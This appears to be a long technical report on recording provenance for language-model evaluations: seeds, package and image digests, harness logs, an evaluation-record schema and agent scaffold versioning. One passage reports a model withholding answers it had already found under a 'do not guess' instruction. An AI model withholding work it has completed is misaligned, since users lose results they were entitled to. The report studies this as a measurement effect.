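*JudgeArena* records the commit, the branch, the function that started the run and the exact command. Its field list has no entry for uncommitted edits, so an evaluator who changes one line of the parser and runs it immediately would record the same commit as before. The harness can block such runs, or it can save the edits as a patch file and store the file's digest. The Romanized Nepali researchers adjusted their scripts for each run and hashed the adjusted copies. *DatalogBench* needed two small fixes to other people's software, so it keeps the originals at fixed commits and stores the fixes as committed patches.

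A provenance record should also include package versions. *JudgeArena* lists the installed version of every package that it uses directly, but not the packages that those packages need in turn. A lock file, which a package manager generates, lists all of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a study of how to notice changes in hosted models, published a lock file for its Python packages and a Dockerfile (a recipe for building an image) for everything else. Someone who builds the image later may get newer versions of whatever the Dockerfile doesn't pin, so the digest of the finished image is better evidence. Each version number should identify a single release. Verma's illustrative record gives the version of PyTorch, a library for running models, as "2.x", which fits many releases.

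*JudgeArena* overstates what its records can do when it says that its commit, package versions, resolved arguments, command and prompt digests are enough to reconstruct any evaluation fully. The researchers obtained most of their verdicts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, and none of those five fields identifies the model that answered. The claim is closer to the truth for a judge that runs locally from weights with a known digest.

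### Sampling parameters and seeds

Defaults change, so the record should contain the values that applied after the software filled in the defaults. *JudgeArena* does this for its own settings. Evaluators often don't know a hosted model's default for a setting, in which case they should at least record that they sent no value. *DatalogBench* requested temperature 0 from the DeepSeek models and used 1 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Its documentation states that it sent no sampling settings to Claude Opus 5 or Gemini.

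A null value can mean different things in different records. In the provenance table of *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a null temperature means that the researchers did not send the parameter. In *JudgeArena*'s metadata, a null package version means that an optional package was not installed. Elsewhere, null could easily mean that nobody wrote the value down. Writing "not sent", "not available" or "not recorded" instead removes the ambiguity.

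Even a complete list describes only the request. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests whether a host has swapped the model, notes that hosts choose temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Outsiders can't do much about this except record what happened. For the token cap, that means counting the answers that reached it. In *JudgeArena*'s test of eight open models, 6.5% of answers stopped at the cap, but the share was 24.1% for the smallest version of EuroLLM. That model's cap was 4,096 tokens, the most it can handle, compared with the general setting of 49,152. Readers couldn't have learned from the cap alone how many answers it had cut off.

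Evaluators should record every seed, including those that select or shuffle the items. A seed makes the random number generator produce the same sequence, so the model picks the same tokens if its probabilities for each token are also the same. But those probabilities can differ slightly between runs, so a seed doesn't guarantee the same output. They can differ because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, since it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

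A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations with rounding, and their order can slightly change the result. That order can depend on the hardware, the engine, and how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and all the text after that token may then diverge. In Verma's experiments, changing only the routine that computes attention (the step in which the model relates tokens to one another) altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. The effect on a score can be much smaller, because different wording often gets the same grade. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not the rounding. Many hosts also don't accept a seed for the random draw.

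### Environment

For the environment, the minimum is the digest of the image. *DatalogBench* ran its two coding agents in one image and stored its digest with each of the 816 attempts, together with the version numbers of the compiler and the agent programs, which the harness read from inside the image. All 816 agree. If they had not, the researchers would have known which scores to throw out. (The prompts and tools of an agent need version records of their own.)

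An image's digest covers the files in the image, but not the machine it runs on or the rules it runs under. Changing only the resource limits moved Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores by 6 points, and the image's digest would have stayed the same. Verma adds the model, number and driver version of the graphics processors.

Network access matters whenever the answers are online. The reference solutions in *DatalogBench* are public, so an agent with a web connection could look them up. The researchers allowed connections only to the model's own address. They also confirmed from inside the container that a public web address could not be reached, the model responded, and the agent could not read the reference solution. The result of such a test is better evidence than the network setting, because a setting can be wrong.

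### A run table with holes in it

Real records have gaps, especially when researchers put them together afterwards. These entries come from the provenance table in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*:

| Item | Recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Digest d656353e | Nothing |
| Model weights | Loaded through Unsloth, which uses its own 4-bit copies | Revisions of those copies |
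| Evaluation script for most of the fine-tuned small models | Version 2.2 | Digest, given as "unknown" |
| The same script for two Qwen2.5-3B runs | Digest a231a1ae | Nothing |
| Llama-3.1-8B evaluation | Script version 2.4, digest 51e1bd41 | Launch times |
| Llama-3.2-3B without fine-tuning, bare prompt | Script digest c8a28578, and two launch times almost five hours apart | Which launch time is right |

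The missing weight revisions are a more serious gap than the missing script digest. If Unsloth replaced its copies of the weights, nobody could establish which ones the study had used. The missing digest does little harm, because the researchers kept the individual outputs of 19 runs and recomputed the scores from them. They also repeated one evaluation with different package versions and got identical text and scores, which is reassuring about that model but provides little evidence about the others.

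Verma would prevent such gaps with an automatic check that fails a run if a required field is missing, the scorer has no version, or a revision is a moving name such as "main". The software should create the record at launch and add the digests of the outputs at the end. Recording these fields takes almost no time. A record doesn't require the machine to behave identically each time, and forcing it to, for example with fixed batches, can slow it down considerably.

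### The record for R1

Both M and J are hosted, so R1's record has no weight digests. The values are invented, and the digests are cut to eight characters.

```json
{
  "run_id": "R1",
  "started_utc": "2026-09-14T09:02:11Z",
  "finished_utc": "2026-09-14T09:41:50Z",
  "tested_model": {
    "host": "Provider A",
    "requested": "m-large",
    "served": {"m-large-2026-08-20": 500},
    "weights_digest": "not available",
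    "sampling": {"temperature": 1.0, "top_p": "not sent",
                 "max_tokens": 4096, "seed": "not supported"},
    "system_prompt": "none sent",
    "answers_at_token_cap": 0,
    "failed_calls": 0,
    "probe_answers": "probes/m.json"
  },
  "judge": {
    "host": "Provider B",
    "requested": "j-mini",
    "served": {"j-mini": 500},
    "weights_digest": "not available",
    "sampling": {"temperature": 0, "top_p": "not sent",
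                 "max_tokens": 512, "seed": "not supported"},
    "system_prompt_sha256": "5b1e09c4",
    "template_sha256": "c07d3f6a",
    "parser": "verdict.py, last match",
    "sees_reasoning": false,
    "unreadable_verdicts": 0,
    "probe_answers": "probes/j.json"
  },
  "dataset": {
    "name": "harmful-requests",
    "revision": "8e41d7b2",
    "items": 500,
    "distinct_items": 500,
    "sorted_rows_sha256": "f2a96c18",
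    "canonical_form": "sorted-json, version 1",
    "order_sent": "items.txt"
  },
  "code": {
    "harness_and_analysis_commit": "41c7e0da",
    "uncommitted_edits": "none",
    "lock_file_sha256": "93bd520e"
  },
  "environment": {
    "image": "sha256:d81f4b37",
    "hardware": "4 CPU cores, 16 GB memory",
    "resource_limits": "none set",
    "network": "Provider A and Provider B only"
  },
  "outputs": {
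    "answers_sha256": "6ea2c95f",
    "verdicts_sha256": "b40d718c"
  },
  "result": {
    "complied": 12,
    "rate": 0.024,
    "interval": "Wilson, 95%",
    "low": 0.014,
    "high": 0.041
  }
}
```

The "served" fields count how many calls returned each name, so a switch halfway through the run would show up as two entries. The probe answers are files instead of digests because a hosted model may word its answers differently each time, and a digest would then change even if the model stayed the same.

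The weakest entry is the judge's served identifier. Provider B returns the same undated name that the evaluators requested, so if it updated J the next day, the record of a second run would show the same names. The probe questions might reveal a new model, but J could become slightly stricter and still answer simple questions as before. A better probe would have J regrade, at every run, a few dozen saved answers from M that are borderline between refusing and complying. A shift in those verdicts would warn evaluators that the 500 verdicts counted in the result may have shifted too.

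## What do harnesses and experiment trackers record by default?

R1's record has dozens of fields, and evaluators are unlikely to fill them in by hand for every run. Fields that their software doesn't record automatically will often be missing.

Harnesses, such as Inspect, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Stanford's HELM, handle the items and the answers, so they can store both. Experiment trackers, such as the widely used MLflow and Weights and Biases, store the parameters, metrics and files of any machine-learning run. DVC (Data Version Control) tracks the input and output files of each step of a project. Trackers are good at identifying code and files, but R1's evaluators would have to log details like the judge's name themselves.

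In this table, "automatic" means the tool records the information under its default settings, "optional" means evaluators have to switch it on or supply it, and "absent" means the tool has no standard field for it. The entries for tools other than Inspect describe releases from 2025, and later releases may differ.

| Dependency | Inspect | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | MLflow | Weights and Biases | DVC |
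|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, sampling settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Text of the items | Automatic | Optional | Automatic | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Dataset digest | Absent | Optional | Absent | Optional, sometimes partial | Optional | Automatic for declared files |
| Commit | Automatic | Automatic | Absent | Automatic for scripts | Automatic | Absent, but Git can store DVC's records |
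| Uncommitted edits | Automatic, but only a flag | Absent | Absent | Absent | Automatic, as a patch | New digests for declared files |
| Package versions | Automatic, perhaps not all | Automatic for the main ones | Absent | Optional | Automatic | Optional |
| Image digest | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Optional | Absent |

No tool fills every row automatically, and none of the three harnesses has a field for the image digest.

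### Inspect

An Inspect log consists of a header and the samples, where a sample is one test item together with the model's answer and its score. Most of the configuration is in a part of the header called EvalSpec. Going by UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for these logs, R1's EvalSpec would contain the following:

| Field | Content for R1 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Task version and arguments | A version number, and all arguments including defaults | The task's author can reword requests and forget to raise the number |
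| Revision | Git repository, commit, flag for uncommitted changes | The changes themselves are missing |
| Packages | Package versions | The list may be incomplete |
| Model and model roles | M's requested name, and J as the grader | The names may be aliases |
| Generation settings | Temperature and token cap | These are the values specified, which may differ from the values sent |
| Dataset | Name, location, number of samples, their identifiers, whether shuffled | No digest of the content |
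| Sandbox | Type and configuration file | No digest of the image |

The flag for uncommitted changes is less useful than it looks because it also turns on when the folder contains untracked files (files that nobody has added to Git). According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes its logs to a subfolder of the evaluators' working folder by default. Unless they tell Git to ignore that subfolder, the log of the first run is an untracked file, and the flag will be on for every later run. Evaluators who want to know what changed have to save a patch themselves.

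The missing dataset digest is easier to work around. Each sample in the log contains its input and target, so anyone with the full log can compute an order-insensitive digest afterwards. This doesn't work if the evaluators turned off sample logging or share only the header. R1's evaluators might well share only the header, because the requests are dangerous to publish. The header identifies the dataset only by its name, location and item numbers, which can all stay the same when the requests change. The evaluators could fix this by computing the digest before the run and putting it in the header's free-form metadata field. Any extra files that come with the samples need their own digests, because the log lists the files without their contents.

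The image is harder to recover. If the sandbox's configuration file names an image by its digest, and the file is in the repository, the commit identifies the image indirectly. If the file contains only a tag, no documented field shows which image the tag pointed to on the day of the run. The sandbox field wouldn't help for R1 in any case, because a sandbox is the isolated environment in which an agent's code runs, and R1 has no agent. R1's environment image is the one the harness itself runs in, and EvalSpec has no field for it.

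Inspect keeps better records of hosted models. Its samples can include the model name the provider returned, which Batzner and colleagues use when they convert Inspect logs for their database. In their example, a run that requested gpt-4o-mini used gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. The samples also list token counts for each model and role, and any fallbacks, where a second model answered in place of the first.

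### What Inspect keeps of the raw traffic

The generation settings in the header are the ones the evaluators asked for, but Inspect can adjust a request before sending it. Since version 0.3.263, for example, it has dropped the temperature and issued a warning when a request to GPT-5.5 or a later OpenAI model sets a temperature but no reasoning effort. According to Inspect's changelog, those models had been rejecting such requests with an error. A temperature of 0 in the header therefore doesn't prove that the provider received that setting.

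The raw request is better evidence. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses for the first few calls to each model and for all failed calls. Evaluators can use these to check whether the payload included a temperature at the start of the run, but R1 makes 1,000 calls, 500 to M and 500 to J, and the log would contain the raw text of only a handful. Evaluators can log all of them with --log-model-api. The default saves storage, which matters for long agent runs but hardly for R1.

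Inspect also stores the identifiers that providers attach to requests and responses, regardless of the raw logging setting. UK AISI suggests using them to point a provider to a specific request. The request identifiers are available for OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, though not when evaluators send requests in batches. They don't show which weights produced an answer, but the provider might be able to look that up.

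Inspect also lets an operator change some settings during a run, such as the limit on how many tokens a sample may use. The log keeps the launch values and separately lists each change with who made it, when and why. After a change, someone who reads only the launch values will get the wrong settings. UK AISI provides two functions that apply the changes in order and return the settings in effect when the run ended.

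The answers in one log may come from different days. If a run fails halfway and the evaluators retry it, Inspect reuses the finished samples and matches them to the dataset by identifier. If someone rewords request 17 between the two attempts but keeps its identifier, the retry could keep M's answer to the old wording. A careful reader could notice both problems from each sample's input and start time, but not from the header alone.

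### Logs that misstate a setting

All of this depends on the harness writing its log correctly. It usually does, but a harness is a large program that changes often. Inspect had 26 releases between version 0.3.261 on 30 August 2026 and version 0.3.287 on 31 October, and several of them fixed faults in the logs.

One fault concerned Inspect's cache, which can store a model's answer and reuse it when a request is repeated. Evaluators can choose how long a stored answer stays valid, but until version 0.3.286, a cache set never to expire read back from the log as one that expired after a week. If R1's evaluators had used such a cache and some of M's answers were three months old, a reader who trusted the log would have concluded that no answer was older than a week. Version 0.3.286 also fixed a fault that made some caches in sets of evaluations expire after a week even though the evaluators had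 set them never to expire.

The changelog doesn't give the cause. A plausible cause is that the log stores "never" as an empty value, and the code that reads it fills in a default. The same release fixed a similar fault in edited scores, where a field that someone had cleared read back as "unchanged".

Other faults affected more than settings:

- Before version 0.3.284, if an agent edited a message after the model had read or written it, the logged input or output could change too. The log then contained text that the model had never seen or produced.
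- Before version 0.3.273, one configuration of the built-in graders could use the wrong judge model when evaluators ran a task on several models at once.
- Before version 0.3.262, approval policies, which decide whether an agent may use a tool, were missing from the log if the evaluators had set them on the task.

Most runs were probably unaffected by these faults, since each occurs only with a particular combination of features. But the wrong values look normal, so nobody can detect the faults from the affected field alone. The best protection is the harness version in the packages field. A reader who knows that a log comes from version 0.3.270 can check later changelog entries for faults that apply to it.

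The Inspect version also affects scores. Before version 0.3.262, Inspect's built-in graders counted garbled verdicts as correct, such as "CI", which combines the letters for correct and incorrect. Those samples now get no score. Version 0.3.264 began to recognise multiple-choice answers in bold type, which had counted as wrong. Version 0.3.270 changed how one text-overlap score counts repeated words.

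### lm-evaluation-harness and HELM

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness writes one results file per run with the model's name and arguments, the configuration of each task, the scores, the harness version and a Git commit. It looks up the commit for the folder from which the evaluators started the run. If they installed the harness as a package and started it from their own project, the file records their project's commit instead of the harness's. The file has no flag for uncommitted edits. For runs that use a chat template, the file also contains the template's text and hash.

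Its most useful feature for comparing runs is optional. When evaluators turn on the logging of samples, the harness stores three hashes for every item: one of the item as it appears in the dataset, one of the finished prompt, and one of the target. Together, these can narrow down what changed between two runs:

| Change | Item hash | Prompt hash | Target hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords the question | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
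| Someone corrects the reference answer | Changes | Usually stays the same | Changes |
| A new harness version formats the prompt differently | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| A new harness version scores answers differently | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

These hashes could have narrowed the dispute over LLaMA 65B's scores. If all three had matched on every item between an older and a newer commit of the harness, the prompts and questions could not have caused the difference, leaving the tokenization, the scoring and the model itself as possible causes.

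The harness also combines the hashes of all items into one hash per task. It joins them in run order, so reordering the dataset changes the task hash. When two task hashes differ, comparing the item hashes shows whether the content changed or only the order.

HELM splits its record across several files, described by Batzner and colleagues, whose converter has to read them together. The central file, the run specification, names the scenario (HELM's term for a test), the metrics, and the settings for turning items into prompts and sending them to the model. A second file contains every request, with its prompt, references, answer and time. Others hold the scenario's details, the scores for each item and the overall statistics.

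The same run specification can produce different test items, as it did in the product-matching test after the pandas update. The specification doesn't include package versions, so nobody could have found the cause from it. The file of requests contains the actual pairs, so someone who archives only the specification and the final scores would discard the file that reveals the problem.

### MLflow, Weights and Biases, and DVC

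MLflow stores the parameters and metrics that a program passes to it. It also records the commit for runs started as a script from a Git repository. It can store a dataset digest if the program passes the dataset to the `log_input` function.

That digest doesn't always cover every row. In the 2025 source code, the function for pandas tables hashes at most the first 10,000 rows, and only the columns that contain text or numbers. It then adds the total row count and the column names, and keeps the first eight characters of the result. R1's 500 requests are well under the limit, but in a longer test someone could reword row 10,001 without changing the digest.

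The restriction to text and numbers is more likely to affect evaluations. Many datasets store a prompt as a list of chat messages, and a column of lists doesn't count as either. If R1's requests had this format, its evaluators could replace all 500 and get the same digest, provided the other columns didn't change. They can avoid this by converting each list to text before logging the dataset.

Weights and Biases captures the most about code by default. In a Git repository, it saves the commit, a patch of uncommitted edits, the installed packages, the command, and hardware details. The patch covers only files that Git already tracks, so it would miss a new parser that hasn't been added to Git. Evaluators have to record everything else about the evaluation explicitly, including the model names, the temperature, and the datasets, which they can store as artifacts (versioned collections of files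 with digests).

DVC works from a list of declared files. Evaluators describe each step of their project by its command, the files and parameters that it needs, and the files that it produces. When DVC runs the step, it writes a lock file with the digest of every declared file. For R1, the lock file might look like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

```yaml
stages:
  run_r1:
    cmd: python run_r1.py
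    deps:
    - path: requests.jsonl
      md5: 7c1f04be
    - path: run_r1.py
      md5: e95a3d20
    params:
      params.yaml:
        tested_model: m-large
        judge: j-mini
        temperature: 1.0
    outs:
    - path: verdicts.jsonl
      md5: 20b8c6f7
```

DVC hashes whole files, so the digest of requests.jsonl covers every row. The digest of run_r1.py includes uncommitted edits because DVC hashes the file on disk. But DVC hashes only declared files, so if run_r1.py imports the parser from an undeclared file, a change to the parser doesn't change any of the input digests. DVC uses the lock file to decide whether a step needs rerunning, but the file records J only by name, so an update by Provider B would not trigger a rerun.

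The trackers' strengths mostly cover the harnesses' gaps, so it makes sense to use one of each. If R1's evaluators ran Inspect under Weights and Biases, Inspect would record the items, answers and served names, and Weights and Biases would record the patch and the package list. The evaluators would still have to add the dataset and image digests themselves.

### Every Eval Ever

The logs of different harnesses have incompatible formats, which makes it laborious to compare results across them. Every Eval Ever, the database from Batzner and colleagues, has a common format for this purpose. Version 0.2.2 of its schema (the definition of which fields a record may contain) describes one run of one model in a JSON file. These are its main parts:

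| Part | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, and whether the result comes from a run or from a publication | Yes |
| Evaluation library | Name and version of the harness | Yes |
| Model | Identifier and developer, and optionally the host or the inference engine | Yes |
| Results | For each metric, the dataset, the score and how to interpret it | Yes |
| Generation settings | Temperature, token cap and so on | No |
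| Time of the evaluation | When the run took place | No |
| Item-level file | Prompts, answers and scores, linked by a checksum | No |

The researchers require few fields because they also want to include old results, for which much of the information no longer exists. Contributors can put any other details in free-form fields.

The schema's best feature for provenance is a hash of each item's input and reference answer, stored in the item-level file. It lets people match items across runs by content even when the numbering is unreliable. These hashes revealed the mismatch in the product-matching test.

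The project has converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. They save a lot of work, but a converted record contains less than the original log, and some of its contents are guesses. The schema has no dedicated fields for a Git commit, uncommitted edits, a full package list or an image digest. The Inspect converter takes the harness version from the packages field and keeps the sandbox configuration, but its published description doesn't mention the commit. If R1's evaluators converted their log, they should check whether the commit survived and add it by hand if it didn't.

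The converter also replaces the requested model name with the served one where it can, as with gpt-4o-mini. This records more precisely which model answered, but it removes the requested name from the main identifier, and readers need both names to spot a mismatch.

When information is missing from the original log, the converters sometimes fill in a substitute:

| Missing from the log | What the converter uses |
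|---|---|
| Numeric score for an item (lm-evaluation-harness) | A score of 0, marked as incorrect |
| Score for an item (Inspect) | A comparison of the answer with the target |
| Exact-match score for an item (HELM) | A comparison of the answer with the correct references |
| Times of the requests (HELM) | The time at which someone created the record |

These substitutes are reasonable for a test with literal right answers, but they would be wrong for R1. Its targets are only guidance for the judge, so no answer from M will match them. If J had failed to return a verdict for some items, the converter for Inspect would compare M's answers with the guidance and mark them incorrect, whether or not M had complied. Four missing verdicts that should have been "complied" would be enough to overturn R1's claim. The substitute date is just as misleading, because an evaluation from 2023 could appear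 in the database as one from 2026. The project has a better rule for generation settings, which is to leave out an unknown value and record that it is missing.

The schema is still changing. In July 2026, EvalEval's *Review summary*, the project group's list of comments on version 0.2.2, had 79 open comments and none resolved. One contributor pointed out that a record's identifier combines the evaluation's name, the model's name and the time the record was created. Two runs with different temperatures therefore get identifiers that differ only in their timestamps, and so do two submissions of the same run. Another noted that averages over a set of tests look the same as results from a single test. A record can also describe only one tested model, so a system that routes questions to several models doesn't fit yet. The schema has a separate field for the judge within the metric's details.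 The Inspect converter fills it in if the log lists the judge and its prompt among the grader's parameters.

Batzner and colleagues don't present their format as a replacement for a harness's own record. They note that it can show that two runs disagree but can't always show why, especially when the record lacks details of how the model was served. Evaluators who submit a converted record should therefore keep the original log, and can put its digest in the additional details so others can confirm which log the record came from.

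## How are agent scaffolds, system prompts and tools versioned?

R1 sends M one request and reads one answer, so there is little software between the model and the score. In an agent test, the scaffold carries out the actions specified in M's output, returns the results to M and determines how much of M's earlier work is included in its input. Changing any of this can change the score even if M stays the same.

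Batzner and colleagues compare agent results from their database in a case study. Some come from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the findings of research papers. Two Anthropic models each ran in two scaffolds: CORE-Agent, which the test's developers wrote for it, and Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent (accuracy and total cost):

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
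|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |

Opus 4.5, the newer model, did worse than the older one with CORE-Agent but far better with Claude Code. The CORE-Agent gap is only four of the test's 45 tasks and could be chance, but the Claude Code gap is 16 tasks, which is too large for that. The published table lists the scaffolds without version numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Claude Code changed between the two models' runs. If it did, part of the 16-task gap also comes from the scaffold.

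Cost can differ between scaffolds even when accuracy doesn't. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose digital agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both Codex and OpenClaw, but the run cost $111 in Codex and $166 in OpenClaw. In the benchmark's own Cocoa Agent, the same model scored 36.6% and cost $342.

The CORE-Bench figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine agent tests, with 21,730 attempts in all. On a web navigation test, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so using either scaffold alone would bias a comparison of the two companies' models. The paper also reports a ninefold difference in cost between two set-ups whose accuracy differed by two points. The set-ups were GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, so the difference in cost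 can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what the model can retain. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

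The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The first is from "max" and the second from "high". These are four of the six levels that ARC Prize tested, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
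| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap, which is 36 points when both runs use max effort and 45 when both use high. Effort also seems to matter a great deal on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be noise.

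OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The company has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its result. The two scores don't separate the effects of the two settings.

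OpenAI's version also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI, this makes little difference here because most of the text consists of game grids in which each character is one token. It would make a big difference in ordinary English prose, where a token is several characters. A record with the entry "context limit: 175,000" would fit both versions.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. People can easily omit these labels when they quote the scores. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.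 TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. It is fairer to compare Astra's Standard score of 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, but even that assumes the Standard harness didn't change between the two tests. Evaluators would need the harness commit from each run to check.

### The parts that need a version

| Part | A change that could alter the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop | The agent has to write a plan before it acts | Commit |
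| System prompt | Someone adds an instruction not to guess | Text and digest |
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas (lists of a tool's parameters) | A description warns against some uses of the tool | Text and digest |
| Tool implementations | The search tool returns five results instead of ten | Commit of the tools' code |
| Context management | The scaffold deletes old messages instead of condensing them | Method, and size limit with its unit |
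| Retry rules | An invalid action now costs a turn | Rules, and number of retries |
| Limits on turns, tokens, time and money | The agent gets 100 turns instead of 30 | Every value, and how many tasks reached it |
| Sub-agents | A cheaper model takes over the searches | A full record for each sub-agent |
| External services | A web page changes | Time of each call, and the response |

Small changes in wording can affect an agent's accuracy. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that the instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which withheld answers even after finding the right information.

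Limits and feedback between turns are also part of the agent. In *DatalogBench*, two coding agents solved up to 86.8% of the tasks, while the best result from prompting a model directly was 75.7%. The agents had up to four turns, and after each one the harness ran their program on a sample input and returned the compiler's error or some of the wrong results. A directly prompted model got one attempt and no feedback. With a limit of one turn, the agents would probably have lost some of their lead.

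An unchanged scaffold can also stop working. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed one argument from its interface for o3 and o4-mini. They warn that scaffolds can fail silently, making the model look weak. Evaluators should therefore record failed calls along with the scaffold's version.

As with the judge's prompt, the record needs the text as well as the digest, because a digest identifies a prompt without showing what it contains. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service test, had test items among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they analysed the logs, after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold.

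Scaffold code can contain much of a solution too. The Decoder, a news site, reports that with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### A digest of what the model receives

Developers choose version numbers by hand and often don't raise them for edits that look minor. A digest of the rendered prompt and tool definitions changes with every edit. "Rendered" means the text after the software has filled in its templates and combined the pieces.

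Hashing the source files separately is not enough, because their instructions can conflict when combined. AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but one scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models then put an explanation in the answer field and lost points. Neither instruction was wrong by itself, and only the rendered prompt contains both.

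To compute the digest, the harness captures the first request of a task just before it is sent. It replaces whatever varies between tasks, such as the task's text, today's date and the names of temporary folders, with fixed placeholders, and saves the real values elsewhere. Without the placeholders, a system prompt that contains the date would produce a new digest every day. The harness then writes the system prompt and the tool definitions in a canonical form and hashes them. Unlike the rows of R1's dataset, the tools should stay in their original order, because a model might call the ones at the top more often.

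Suppose R1's evaluators turn their test into an agent test. M can now search the web, read files and send emails, and one of the harmful requests is to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. M receives this definition of the email tool:

```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "description": "Send an email to any address.",
 "parameters": {"to": "string", "subject": "string", "body": "string"}}
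```

The tool runs on a separate server, which sends its tool definitions to the scaffold at the start of each task. Later, the server's developer changes the tool's description to "Send an email that the recipient would want to get." but leaves the code that sends the email unchanged. Because the description is part of M's input, M might now refuse to send the phishing email.

The evaluators compute an agent digest from four parts:

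A = H(c, p, t, s)

Here c is the scaffold's commit, p the digest of the system prompt, t the digest of the tool definitions, and s the digest of the settings, such as turn limits and retry rules. With invented values:

| Field | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold version | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 |
| Scaffold commit (c) | 7d20e9b1 | 7d20e9b1 |
| System prompt (p) | 2f6ac813 | 2f6ac813 |
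| Tool definitions (t) | 90be47d5 | c3518fa2 |
| Settings (s) | 5a7e01c4 | 5a7e01c4 |
| Agent digest (A) | e4d92b06 | 18f7ac5e |

The version number and the commit are the same as before, because nobody changed the scaffold. The agent digest is new, so this is a new version of the agent, and the digest of the tool definitions shows where the change is. If the evaluators store the agent digest with every task and the edit came after task 200 of 500, they can separate the first 200 results from the last 300. If they stored only the version number, they would report one compliance rate for two different agents.

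One argument against relying on such a digest is that it can miss changes to the agent. A different digest means that something changed, but agents with the same digest are only certain to share the four listed parts. For a similar reason, Batzner and colleagues deliberately gave their database no standard fingerprint for evaluations. They give each run a random identifier instead, because they don't assume that any fixed list of settings identifies an evaluation uniquely.

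### Changes that leave the digest the same

The most obvious gap is a tool's implementation. If the developer of a tool server makes its search tool return five results instead of ten, the tool's name, description and schema can all stay the same, so a record of those three fields won't show the change. Evaluators who run the server themselves can add its commit to the record. If another company runs it, evaluators can call each tool with a few fixed inputs before every run and compare the outputs with earlier ones.

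Live web pages are harder to version because their content can change without any change to the code. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents came across a reference answer online, in either a copy of the dataset or a paper. A test like this can become easier once someone uploads the answers, even if the model, scaffold and questions stay the same. Evaluators can save every page the agent opens, along with the time, to see later what it read. But they can't fully repeat the run from the saved pages, since an agent that takes a different path will request pages that nobody saved.

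A digest of the first request can also miss differences in context management. Two harnesses could send identical first requests but differ from the second request on, because only one passes along the model's earlier reasoning. The settings digest covers this if the settings include context management. But a provider could improve its compaction feature without renaming the setting, and the evaluators would have no version number to record.

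### How existing tools record an agent

The harness behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard works with almost any agent because it only requires the scaffold to provide one function that takes a task and returns a response. But this function doesn't expose the agent's prompts or limits. The harness does log all calls to the model, and these logs should contain the rendered prompts and tool definitions. Evaluators could compute digests from the logs later, but they would still need the scaffold's commit.

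AI Alliance's *cube-harness*, software from an association of companies and universities, is more structured because it keeps an agent's configuration in a typed object and saves that object with every experiment. In one example, the evaluators load the ready-made "swe" configuration and set its cost limit to $2. Many different agents could start from "swe", so the saved object identifies the agent much better than the name does.

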